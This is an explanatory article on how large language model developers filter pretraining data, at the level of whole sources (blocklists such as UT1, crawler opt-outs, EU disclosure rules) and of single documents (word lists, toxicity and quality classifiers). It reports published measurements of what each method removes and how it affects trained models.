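# Filtering pretraining data by source or by document, and the effects on model behavior

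## What does it mean to filter training data by source or by document?

Pretraining data filtering is the selection of text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a large language model's development. In this stage, engineers feed the model trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) and adjust it to get better at predicting the next one. Most of that text comes from the public web, which is full of material that is of little use for training, such as menus, error messages, keyword spam, pornography and repeated boilerplate. Developers therefore discard most of what they collect before training begins.

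*Source-level filtering* keeps or discards all text from a website, domain or collection. *Document-level filtering* keeps or discards each page or text according to its content. Most large projects do some of both.

### Pages, hosts, domains and collections

Filtering usually starts with Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new crawl of the web nearly every month. The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. The pages in the slightly smaller August crawl came from 40.2 million hosts and 33.1 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

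A page is whatever sits at one web address, or URL. A host is the full site name in that address, such as en.wikipedia.org. A registered domain is the part that somebody can buy from a registrar, here wikipedia.org; that is how Greg Lindahl put it when he answered a question from Shukayev (2024), in *Definition of domain*, on Common Crawl's mailing list. For Wikipedia the distinction hardly matters. For blogs it matters a great deal. In the December 2025 crawl, Common Crawl counted 19.4 million pages under the single domain blogspot.com, spread over 243,824 hosts. That domain is [all Blogger blogs combined](#), as

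*Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* describes a domain that contains nearly a quarter of a million separate blog addresses. A filter that rejects the domain removes all of them, while a filter that works by host can remove just one.

A collection is a body of text gathered under one name, such as English Wikipedia, a set of court opinions, or the papers on a preprint server. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses "document" to mean the text scraped from a single URL. Outside the web, a whole book usually counts as one document, so removing a book can discard a hundred times as much text as removing a web page.

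### One page through a pipeline

Suppose someone has written a post about baking bread on a Blogspot blog, and Common Crawl has captured it. What happens next differs a little between developers, but *FLUX* (2026), which proposes a new pipeline, describes the core design of existing ones as largely homogeneous. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published unusually full counts for their pipeline in *Olmo 3*. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and its web data began as 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls.

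Filtering starts with the page's web address. Software checks it against a URL blocklist, a list of addresses or domains whose pages are all discarded, or searches it for banned words. This takes little compute because it doesn't require the page's text. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model for mobile phones, describes such lists as a common first step before text extraction. The model's developers used one to exclude adult sites, malware, fake news and other categories. Olmo 3's URL filters removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the pool.

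A crawler stores the post as HTML, which mixes the recipe with menus, adverts and code, so an extraction program next tries to pull out the main text. A small classifier then predicts the language. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) dropped pages whose top language score was below 0.65. They also kept only English pages, so this stage removed about half of all documents.

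Heuristic rules account for most of the remaining removals. They are simple checks of form, such as whether a text is too short or too long, contains too many symbols, or repeats itself. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, the length rules alone removed 40% of the original pool, the symbol rules 22%, and the repetition rules 12.5%. Other rules delete single lines, such as "items in cart", and keep the rest of the page. After all this filtering, 38.7 billion documents remained.

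Deduplication cut that number to 9.7 billion. If other sites have copied the bread post and changed only the header, the Olmo 3 software keeps the copy with the latest crawl date, which may not be the one on the author's own blog.

Classifier scores come last. A quality classifier scores a document by its resemblance to text that the developers have chosen as good, and many pipelines remove every document on the wrong side of a threshold. Ettinger and colleagues instead sorted the web text into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, then used the grade to set how often a document would appear in training. In one example they give, the bottom 40% is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final training mix, roughly one for every eighty at the start.

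Developers order the filtering steps partly by how much compute each one takes, and the order affects the share of documents each step removes. The Olmo 3 team ran its slow language check near the end, where it removed only 2.4% of the pool, mostly because other rules had already discarded so much. A filter that removes a small percentage is therefore not necessarily lenient. Some pipelines also omit steps. Penedo and colleagues used no quality classifier because they feared it would introduce further bias, and they still removed nearly 90% of the documents.

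### Where the common methods fall

The two levels differ in whether the decision to keep or discard text applies to a whole source or to a single document. If the same bread recipe appears word for word on two websites, a source-level filter may keep one copy and discard the other, but a document-level filter must treat both alike.

| Method | What settles the decision | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted collection | Membership of a named body of text | Source |
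| URL blocklist | The domain or address | Source |
| Banned words in the URL | The wording of one address | Source, though it can single out a page |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Votes for a link to one page | Between the two |
| Word list | Any listed term in the text | Document |
| Toxicity classifier | Estimated offensiveness of the text | Document |
| Quality classifier | Resemblance to text chosen as good | Document |

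OpenWebText, a well-known example of the Reddit method, consists of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The method selects individual pages from any site, but it relies on Reddit users' votes rather than software that reads the pages. A page that Reddit users never came across is left out, however good it is.

Quality classifiers score each document, but their examples of good text usually come from trusted sources such as Wikipedia or books, so this document-level method also reflects a preference about sources. Developers may also exclude a source without thinking it is bad. For example, Penedo and colleagues blocked Wikipedia and arXiv because they expected users to add those collections separately.

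Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, sorted the filtering strategies they found in 55 technical reports into eight types, most of which fit in the table. The "safety policy" type, for example, does not, because the developer says it removes harmful content under its own policies but not at what level it filters. They report that disclosure has been getting worse, which makes it hard to tell at which level many current models' data was filtered.

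### C4 and the Pile

Two public datasets appear often in research on filtering. Raffel and colleagues created the first, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), for *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They took the text of a single web crawl from April 2019 and cleaned it with a short set of rules. They kept only lines that ended in a full stop or similar mark and had at least three words. They discarded pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with a curly bracket (a sign of computer code), and pages that a language detector did not rate as English with a probability of at least 0.99. They also discarded any page containing a word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". All of these rules apply to documents or parts of documents, regardless of which website they came from.

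Dodge and colleagues later released C4 with and without the word list, which makes it possible to see what that one rule did:

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English text, otherwise uncleaned | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All rules except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All rules | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed under 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The discarded pages were, on average, more than three times as long as those kept. This is expected, because a single listed word is enough to remove a page and longer pages have more chances to contain one.

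For *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) chose 22 sources by hand and assembled 825 GiB of text from them. The largest sources, by share of the weighted total, are Pile-CC, a filtered portion of Common Crawl (18%); biomedical papers from PubMed Central (14%); Books3, a collection of pirated books (12%); and OpenWebText2, a newer collection of pages linked from Reddit (10%). The rest includes GitHub code, court opinions, film subtitles and emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Some sources are repeated, so one full pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times.

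The Pile's source labels let experimenters remove one source, train a new model and compare the results. Removing OpenWebText2 is source-level filtering in this sense, even though Reddit users' votes selected its pages one at a time. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran experiments of this kind in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* and called them "domain filtering", where a domain is one of the Pile's sources or a group of them, not a web domain. Their "unfiltered" C4 leaves out the original word-list filter, which they tested separately, but it has still been through the other cleaning rules.

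### What the filtering is for

Developers filter for at least three reasons. The oldest is to keep text that teaches the model enough to justify the computing time. Another is to remove text that might lead a model to insult, demean or threaten people. A third is to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, so that the model never learns it.

These aims call for different filters because they target different text. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had, on the whole, higher quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. Books were the clearest example, since they were well written but contained a lot of material that a toxicity classifier flags. When the researchers removed low-quality documents, their models did better on standard tasks but also produced more toxic text. A virology paper containing dangerous knowledge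 may be polite, well written and hosted by a university, so a word list, a toxicity classifier and a blocklist of adult sites would all miss it. A filter strict enough to catch it is likely to remove ordinary biology too.

In practice the aims overlap. Raffel and colleagues listed offensive language alongside placeholder text and source code as content unlikely to help with their tasks, so the most criticised harm filter in the field was originally meant to make the data more useful. A filter meant to reduce one harm can also cause another. Stranisci and Hardmeier count the underrepresentation of vulnerable groups as a harm, which a filter can cause by removing a group's own writing along with insults about the group.

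### Base models, post-training and two meanings of "toxic"

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and behaves little like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3, this meant fine-tuning on example answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely in post-training. The boundary between the two stages has become less clear, though. About 6% of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining, a short phase before the base model is finished, were instruction data.

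Filtering pretraining data affects the base model, but most people only use the post-trained one. A difference between two base models may shrink, disappear or grow during post-training, and testing only the base models doesn't show which will happen.

Toxic generation is a model's tendency to produce toxic text when prompted. Toxicity detection is its ability to recognize such text, which a social network's moderation system needs. A model could be good at detection and rarely generate toxic text, which is what most developers would want, but training text that teaches detection may also teach generation.

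To measure toxic generation, Longpre and colleagues gave their models prompts likely to draw out biased or toxic replies and counted how many continuations received a high score from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. To measure toxicity detection, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive or hateful language and then tested it on new ones. The detection labels came from other datasets, but the generation test used the same classifier that had filtered the training data, so any kind of toxicity Perspective misses would be missed in both the filtering and the scoring.

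## What does filtering by source remove?

Source-level filtering removes the sites on a list, so its effect depends on who wrote the list and why. Language model developers often use a URL blocklist compiled for another purpose. In the published counts, such lists remove less than 1% of web pages, and most of their entries are pornographic sites. Since 2023, site owners have begun telling AI crawlers not to collect their pages. This withholds much more text than the blocklists remove, and a different kind, including a lot of news, science and health information.

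### A blocklist made for schools

Several pipelines use the same blocklist, UT1, which comes from the Université Toulouse Capitole in France. Schools use it to control which sites pupils can open on their networks. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022), people contribute addresses, software finds more through search engines and by exploring sites already on the list, and the maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates the list two or three times a week.

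UT1 is a set of lists, one for each category of site, and a network administrator picks which to apply. Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), a public copy last updated in October 2024, has 4.64 million entries under "adult". It also has categories for malware, gambling, dating, the press (4,574 entries), shopping (36,880), banks, cooking, and sites that young children may visit. A school might want to block shops during lessons, or to allow only the children's sites, so being on UT1 is not a sign that a site is bad.

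For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues used ten of the blocklist's categories, which together have about 4.6 million entries. Nearly 99% of those entries are adult sites, and the category for hate and racism has only 390. This blocklist can't remove much hateful text, because most of it is on sites that nobody would list as hate sites.

They judged adult material by address because classifiers that read the text can discard too much writing by minorities, and word lists discard medical and legal pages. They also searched the addresses for words that suggest adult content, with three degrees of strictness. The most explicit terms disqualify an address even when they occur inside a longer string, since some sites break up their keywords to get past filters. Words such as "porn" count only when they stand alone. Milder words, such as "webcam" and "escort", count only if two of them occur together.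 The team chose the words partly by looking at pages that ToxicBERT, a toxicity classifier, had scored as extreme, so the source-level rule was based partly on document-level scores.

### Why a few large sites account for so much of the error

Before using the blocklist, Penedo and colleagues tested it on 832 million pages. It matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%. Some entries matched a single page, and one matched 79,000. The team manually checked every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages and found pop culture news sites and blogging platforms among them. They removed fewer than 100 domains that were on the list by mistake, but these had accounted for a significant portion of the pages it matched.

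A hundred wrong entries out of 4.6 million is an error rate of about 0.002%, but their effect on the dataset depends on which sites they name, because a model trains on pages and pages are spread very unevenly over sites. A wrong entry for a plumber's website removes a handful of pages, while one for a blogging platform removes tens of thousands. Somebody who checked a thousand entries at random would probably have found no mistakes and concluded that the list was excellent.

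Large platforms are probably also more likely to end up on a blocklist. A host with hundreds of thousands of authors, such as blogspot.com, will have some who post pornography, and a contributor may report the whole domain instead of the offending blog.

Checking the largest matches first quickly finds the mistakes that affect the most pages, but it leaves smaller ones in place. A wrongly listed site with 300 pages in the sample would never have been inspected.

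Abadji and colleagues' work on OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web text, gives some idea of how common those small mistakes are. They used UT1's adult category to tag pages in version 22.01, which tagged 32,870 of 52 million French documents, or about 0.06%. They read the first hundred tagged documents and found that 77 were sexually explicit and 23 were not, including two from LGBTQI+ websites. Because the sample was small and not random, the true error rate could be much higher or lower than 23%.

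Most of the wrongly tagged pages came from sites that should not have been on the list. Abadji and colleagues suspect that pornographic sites once used those domains, which later changed owners. UT1 has a category for reassigned sites, but it held only eight entries in 2024. Tetu.com, which the researchers checked as an example of LGBTQI+ content, alone supplied 1,063 of the tagged documents, or 3.2%.

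The UT1 blocklist also misses some adult content. An earlier audit of OSCAR had found a larger share of adult content than UT1 picked up, so Abadji and colleagues concluded that the blocklist performed badly and that a classifier might do better. The errors are at least reversible, because OSCAR 22.01 keeps the tagged pages and whoever trains a model on it can decide what to do with them.

### The same list under other rules

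| Work | UT1 categories | What happens to a match |
|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | Ten, minus the benign domains they found | Discarded |
| Abadji and colleagues | Adult | Tagged and kept |
| *From Data to Device* | Adult, advertising, malware, phishing, fake news and others | Discarded |
| *FLUX* | Any, according to its appendix | Discarded |

The last of these, the *FLUX* pipeline, has the strictest rule as written. It looks up each page's registered domain in UT1 and rejects the page if the domain is in any UT1 category. Taken literally, this would remove newspapers, shops and recipe sites, as well as the 20 sexual education sites that UT1 lists separately because filters can mistake them for pornography.

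The software may not have done this. The main text describes the step as removing domains associated with adult content, which is a much narrower rule. The blocklist also removed only 12,057 documents from 10,000 archive files of a 2025 crawl. The paper reports this as 0.26% of all tokens, but the total in the same table, 424.9 billion tokens, would make it 0.004%. Either figure seems too small for a filter that rejects every listed newspaper and shop. Anyone who copied the rule from the appendix could easily end up with a different dataset.

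### Where an address works better than the text

Blocklists are still used despite these problems because they take little compute to apply and are hard to evade by changing a site's wording. If a pornographic site misspells every word on a word list, its domain will still match the blocklist. Moving to a new domain does evade the blocklist, but only until someone adds that domain.

The other advantage is that people can check a published list. The owner of a wrongly blocked site can find it on the list, see its category, and write to the maintainer. Penedo and colleagues could correct RefinedWeb's blocklist because they could trace each removal to one line in a file and sort the lines by how much each had removed. A classifier's mistakes can't be corrected by deleting a line, because they are spread over millions of separate scores.

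Most commercial developers give up this advantage by keeping their lists private. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described removing domains known for adult content, domains ranked as harmful under its own safety standards, and websites likely to contain unsafe content or large amounts of personal information. It then counted "dirty words" in the text to catch adult sites that its domain lists had missed. Meta published neither the lists nor the amount of text that each one removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the lists include a large blogging platform. The word count suggests that Meta, like the OSCAR team, found many adult sites that were missing from existing lists.

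Developers of more recent models still filter by web address. The address filters for Olmo 3 in 2025 removed 0.9% of documents, close to the share in Penedo and colleagues' test two years earlier. Both 2026 pipelines in the table use the UT1 blocklist.

Filtering by source can't separate good from bad material on the same host. The UT1 blocklist's category for websites with some adult sections has 157 entries. Whether a developer blocks or keeps these sites, the decision will be wrong for part of each one. Blocking by host can remove one blog without removing the others on its platform, but it can't remove individual discussions from a forum that keeps them all on a single host.

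### Choosing what to let in

A developer can also start from a list of sources to keep. This excludes sites that nobody has heard of, which a blocklist would let through.

In 2019, OpenAI used Reddit upvotes to select pages for WebText, the GPT-2 training dataset that OpenWebText imitates. Penedo and colleagues describe the method as an attempt to copy human curation using a weak signal. The signal is weak partly because the voters weren't trying to choose training data. They may upvote a page because it is informative, because it is funny, or because it makes the other side look stupid.

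BigScience, a large research collaboration, deliberately chose training data for ROOTS, the multilingual dataset behind its 2022 model BLOOM. For part of it, participants proposed websites in languages they knew, and software then pulled those sites' pages from Common Crawl, a method called pseudo-crawling. Penedo and colleagues connect this method to the worry that heavy filtering affects minorities most, and it does let people who can read a language decide what to include. Penedo and colleagues object to curation in general because it takes a lot of labour and yields little text. They wanted trillions of tokens and thought hand-picking could never supply them.

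### Sites that opt out

Website operators can also remove their sites from training data, usually with a file called robots.txt. It sits at the top level of a site and names the crawlers that may not visit. Crawlers don't have to obey it, but Common Crawl does, so a site that blocks its crawler, CCBot, drops out of new crawls and the datasets that developers build on them. European law gives such signals some force. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) explains that the law allows text and data mining unless the rightholder has objected in machine-readable form, and that the EU's AI Act obliges model providers to identify and respect these objections.

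For a developer, honoring these opt-outs is source-level filtering with a blocklist that the sources write. Here the data can be older than the blocklist entries, so a crawl from 2019 still contains text from sites that opted out in 2024. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) therefore applied current opt-outs retroactively, removing text from two existing web datasets, FineWeb and the multilingual FineWeb-2, if the website it came from now blocked popular AI crawlers. Websites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot most often, and the English data lost more tokens than the multilingual data.

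Few sites opt out, but big sites do so more often. Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites from five Central European countries in October 2026 and found opt-outs on between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic). Sites on a list of popular domains opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. He also cites a 2024 audit of three training datasets by Longpre and colleagues, who found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. The share of sites that opt out is therefore a poor estimate of the share of text removed.

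As with the blogging platforms, one decision by a shop platform can determine whether thousands of sites opt out. In the Czech Republic, one template from the shop platform Shoptet produced 78% of all opt-outs. Shoptet seems to have added the opt-out line to its customers' files in a single release in August or September 2026, with "no AI training" preselected. Across the platforms in the study, opt-outs that were on by default reached 60% to 95% of sites, while those that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1%. Shoptet's line states a preference without naming any crawler, so software that looks only for blocked crawlers would keep the shops' text.

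These counts are probably too low. Lawenda took his websites mainly from Common Crawl, which seldom records sites that block it. Slovakia publishes its full domain register, so he could draw a random sample there. Of the Slovak sites missing from the Common Crawl list, 4.78% opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on it.

### Reputable news and misinformation

Many news publishers have opted out of AI crawling. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file in May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. For data from Common Crawl, the relevant crawler is CCBot, which 48% of reputable sites and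 3% of misinformation sites blocked.

Popular sites opt out more, which could explain some of this. But the researchers found the two groups behaved alike only among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites, and differed clearly among less visited sites.

Some sites refuse to serve pages to a visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler, whatever their robots.txt file says, so the gap does not measure what crawlers can actually fetch. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to refuse them. Under the older name Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The study shows that a developer who honours robots.txt loses many more reputable news sites than misinformation sites. The researchers did not examine any training dataset, and how far this loss changes the balance of the text depends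 on what other filters remove.

### What opt-outs do to a trained model

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of removing text from websites that block AI crawlers by training models with and without it. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web dataset, and removed every document whose website blocked any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025. Longpre and colleagues used a similar design when they removed whole sources from the Pile, but here the site owners had chosen what to remove. The filter removed 8% of the tokens, roughly ten times the share of pages that UT1 matched for RefinedWeb. The websites that lost the most documents were mainly about news, science and technology, and health. News articles made up a smaller share of the remaining data and personal blogs a larger share, but the overall mix of topics barely changed.

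They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of each version. Both models saw the same amount of text, so the comparison shows the effect of losing particular sources rather than of having less data. On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the one trained without opted-out sources averaged 42.8. That slight lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, on which the second model scored five points higher. Without Winogrande, the model trained on everything leads slightly, 41.4 to 41.1.

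The two models differed a bit more on a benchmark of factual claims. The model trained without the opted-out text did worse on facts that come from tables and lists, and on false statements written to deceive a model. Fan and colleagues think the first weakness is due to missing science and biomedical pages and the second to missing newspapers, though they didn't test either explanation separately.

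They also simulated every news publisher opting out by filtering out 1,158 news sites as well, which removed about another 4% of the tokens. The average on the standard tests was 42.6. Scores didn't fall on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time, although newspapers ought to matter most for these.

The likely reason is that removing a source doesn't remove what it published. The researchers looked for documents that shared a passage of fifty consecutive words or word fragments with a *New York Times* article. These made up 0.354% of the full dataset and 0.267% of the one that respected opt-outs. Other websites had republished the articles, and filtering by web address doesn't remove those copies. Blocking sites to keep their material out of a model will therefore work best when the material exists in only one place.

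Medical text was harder to replace. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out text, and trained it on another 100 billion tokens with the medical sites put back. It scored 63.0 on questions from biomedical research papers, against 61.4 for a model that continued without those sites, and 46.9 against 44.5 on a set of health and science claims. The gain on biomedical questions didn't appear in a much shorter version of the experiment. The models and the differences were small, and the tests covered knowledge, reasoning and memorization, so they don't show whether opt-outs make a model more or less toxic.

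### Do developers have to name the domains?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must list the top 10% of all domain names the provider scraped, ranked by amount of content, to the extent that the provider used that content in training. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5%, or the top 1,000 domains. A developer who used every registered domain in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl would have to name about 3.3 million. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty over whether the 10% applies to each type of content separately or to all of it together.

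The template is of limited use for finding out what a filter removed. Providers must list domains that went into the model, but they do not have to publish their blocklists. If a small site is absent, the provider may have blocked it, or it may fall outside the top 10%. Providers list domains in the form example.com, so the entry for blogspot.com would be the same whether the developer had kept all of its blogs or a tenth of them. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

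The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty took effect. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five, none of them from a major provider.

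## What does filtering document by document remove?

Document-level filters remove pages that resemble bad text in ways software can check, and they also remove a lot of harmless text. In a sample of pages that C4's word list had removed, fewer than a third belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Toxicity classifiers use more than single words, but they still flag news reports about hatred as hateful. Quality classifiers remove much more text than either. In the pipeline that Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, they discarded half of the text that had passed the earlier filters.

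### A single listed word

C4's software discards a whole page if it contains even one listed word, regardless of context. The list includes "sex", so the software discards a long article on contraception as well as a pornographic story.

According to Dodge and colleagues, the list was created to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Wrongly blocking a word does little harm there, because users can still type it, but in C4 it removes an entire article.

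Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the removed pages and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. The list clearly removed much more than pornography, but the remaining 69% isn't an estimate of over-removal, because some of those pages were probably offensive too. The list also removed African American Language at a far higher rate than most other English, and it missed hateful pages that used innuendo instead of the listed words.

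Word lists of this kind were still used after C4. *Fietje* (2024), on a small Dutch language model, describes one that discards any document containing "zak", which can be an insult but also just means "bag". The developer knew about such double meanings but chose a strict list because the model was continuing its pretraining on high-quality text, not starting from scratch. The developer planned to add other measures, such as automatic classifiers, in later versions.

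### Scores learned from comments

To build a toxicity classifier, people label thousands of comments as toxic or not, and a model trains on these examples until it can predict the label of a comment it hasn't seen. It then gives any new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer discards anything that scores above a chosen threshold.

Perspective API, the Google classifier that Longpre and colleagues used, works this way. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The tool gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit text. Google built it for comment sections, which the definition suits better than web pages, but developers have still used it on training data. In Tech Brew's *How Google's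 forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for the tool, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

Accurate labels don't guarantee an accurate classifier. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes how the Perspective team audited its raters' labels before release, but users still found that harmless comments got high toxicity scores if they mentioned certain identities. A second audit found that most of the training comments that named a race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model had learned to treat those words as signs of toxicity.

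The Allen Institute for AI filtered Dolma, its open pretraining dataset, with much smaller classifiers, built with the program fastText and trained on labeled comments released by Jigsaw. A fastText classifier learns a set of numbers for each word and short run of words, averages them over the text, and turns the average into a score. It is fast enough for billions of pages but captures little of a sentence's structure. Dolma's classifiers score each sentence separately, so a filter can remove an insult and keep the rest of the page. Some filters go further and work on single tokens.

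Anyone can rerun a fastText classifier that its developers have published. Perspective, however, is a Google service, and its last day is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. After it closes, outsiders won't be able to rescore a page to check why a filter that used it removed the page.

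### Pages about harm and harmful pages

A page about suicide prevention and a page that romanticizes suicide share much of their vocabulary. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tried to build a document-level filter that separates them. They sorted pages into three classes. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with a harmful subject. "Topical" pages discuss one neutrally, as a news report or a medical guideline might. "Toxic" pages promote the harm or help people carry it out. The scheme covers hate and violence, misinformation and bias, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm.

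Human labels for millions of pages would have cost too much, so the team wrote a detailed prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested it on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. They then used GPT-4o with this prompt to label three million pages, and used about 258,000 of them to train and test HarmFormer, a much smaller model that is practical to run on a large dataset.

The results below are for detecting toxic pages. Precision is the share of flagged texts that were toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the filter flagged.

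| Filter | Tested on | Source of the labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 491 web pages | Two experts | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o with the prompt | 491 web pages | Two experts | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| HarmFormer | Held-out web pages | GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Perspective API | 1,680 short texts | OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| HarmFormer | 1,680 short texts | OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.64 | 0.84 |

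HarmFormer's 0.88 and 0.81 measure only how well it imitates GPT-4o, so they can't be compared with GPT-4o's own, lower results. Mendu and colleagues don't report HarmFormer's accuracy on the pages that experts labelled. The test pages also contained a far larger share of harmful material than the web does, because the team had left out most of the safe pages. On ordinary web text, more of the pages HarmFormer flags would be harmless, so its precision would be lower.

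HarmFormer also detects some harms much better than others. For sexual content, its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.88. For hate and violence, its precision was 0.59 and its recall 0.44, so about four in ten of the pages it flagged weren't toxic, and it missed more than half of the toxic pages. Most of its false alarms were pages that reported others' hateful words or acts without endorsing them. GPT-4o, which produced HarmFormer's training labels, made the same mistake.

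This kind of mistake could remove a lot of text, because pages about harm are common. By GPT-4o's labels, 3.9% of pages in the FineWeb dataset were toxic and 10.6% were topical. If a filter removed both groups, nearly three-quarters of the pages it discarded would be topical rather than toxic. In raw Common Crawl, where 4.1% of pages were toxic and 3.4% topical, the share would be less than half. Mendu and colleagues think the difference arises because quality filters remove shopping sites, which leaves a higher proportion of news, health and legal pages. If so, a crude toxicity filter does more damage to a dataset that has already been filtered for quality.

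### Why length, quotation and context cause errors

A filter that scores a page by its worst passage is more likely to discard long pages by mistake. Mendu and colleagues ran Perspective on web pages by splitting each page into 500-character pieces and using the highest score, with a threshold of 0.4. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless piece in a hundred, and its errors are independent, it would wrongly discard about 10% of harmless pages with ten pieces and 63% of those with a hundred. C4's word list removed long pages at the highest rate for the same reason.

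Averaging the scores can instead let harmful passages through, because one paragraph of threats hardly changes the average of a long article. A filter can also miss harmful text if it reads only part of a page. Mendu and colleagues trained HarmFormer on inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and it did slightly better than a version limited to 512, probably because some harmful passages come late in a page.

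Quotation causes errors in short texts too. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) includes a table of sentences from a standard benchmark that contain commonly blocked words. In one, a man reportedly called a woman a "terrorist" when they first met. In another, somebody staying with their in-laws feels the urge to shout a swear word. But the table also has a sentence that tells gay people to keep their "disgusting perversion" in the closet, and one that wishes rape on criminals. Unlike a reader, a filter that mostly adds up the words can't tell who is speaking or whether the writer approves.

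Comment classifiers seem to struggle with journalism in particular. A 2021 paper, reposted by the AI Incident Database, tested whether tools such as Perspective could measure incivility in American news and concluded that they were not appropriate for the task. Human readers sometimes can't judge a page from its text alone either. Dodge and colleagues point out that how offensive a word is can depend on who says it, and web pages often don't identify the speaker.

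### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier needs examples of good and bad text, and the usual method gets both without labeling pages by hand. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as good examples and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as bad ones. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart by their words, then used it to score the pages of Common Crawl. OpenAI never released this classifier, but *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a reconstruction trained on 80 million words from each of three good sources and 240 million from Common Crawl.

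Nobody has checked the pages labeled "bad", and many of them are good. The classifier estimates whether a page is more likely to come from the chosen sources than from the web at large, so a well-written page on a subject those sources rarely cover can get a low score.

Brown and colleagues softened the effect by adding chance. They did not set a fixed threshold. For each page, their software drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly gives small numbers and occasionally a large one. It kept the page if

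random number > 1 − score

At the setting used (α = 9), the chance of keeping a page is 1 / (2 − score)⁹, based on NumPy's density for this distribution.

| Score | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 91% |
| 1 | 100% |

A page with a score of 0 still has a 1 in 512 chance of being kept, so such pages can make up a large share of the kept data when most of the web scores badly. If a crawl had a million pages with a score of 0 and 10,000 with a score of 0.9, about 1,950 of the first group and 4,240 of the second would be kept, so nearly a third of the kept pages would have a score of 0. Brown and colleagues deliberately kept some low-scoring pages to include documents unlike their good examples.

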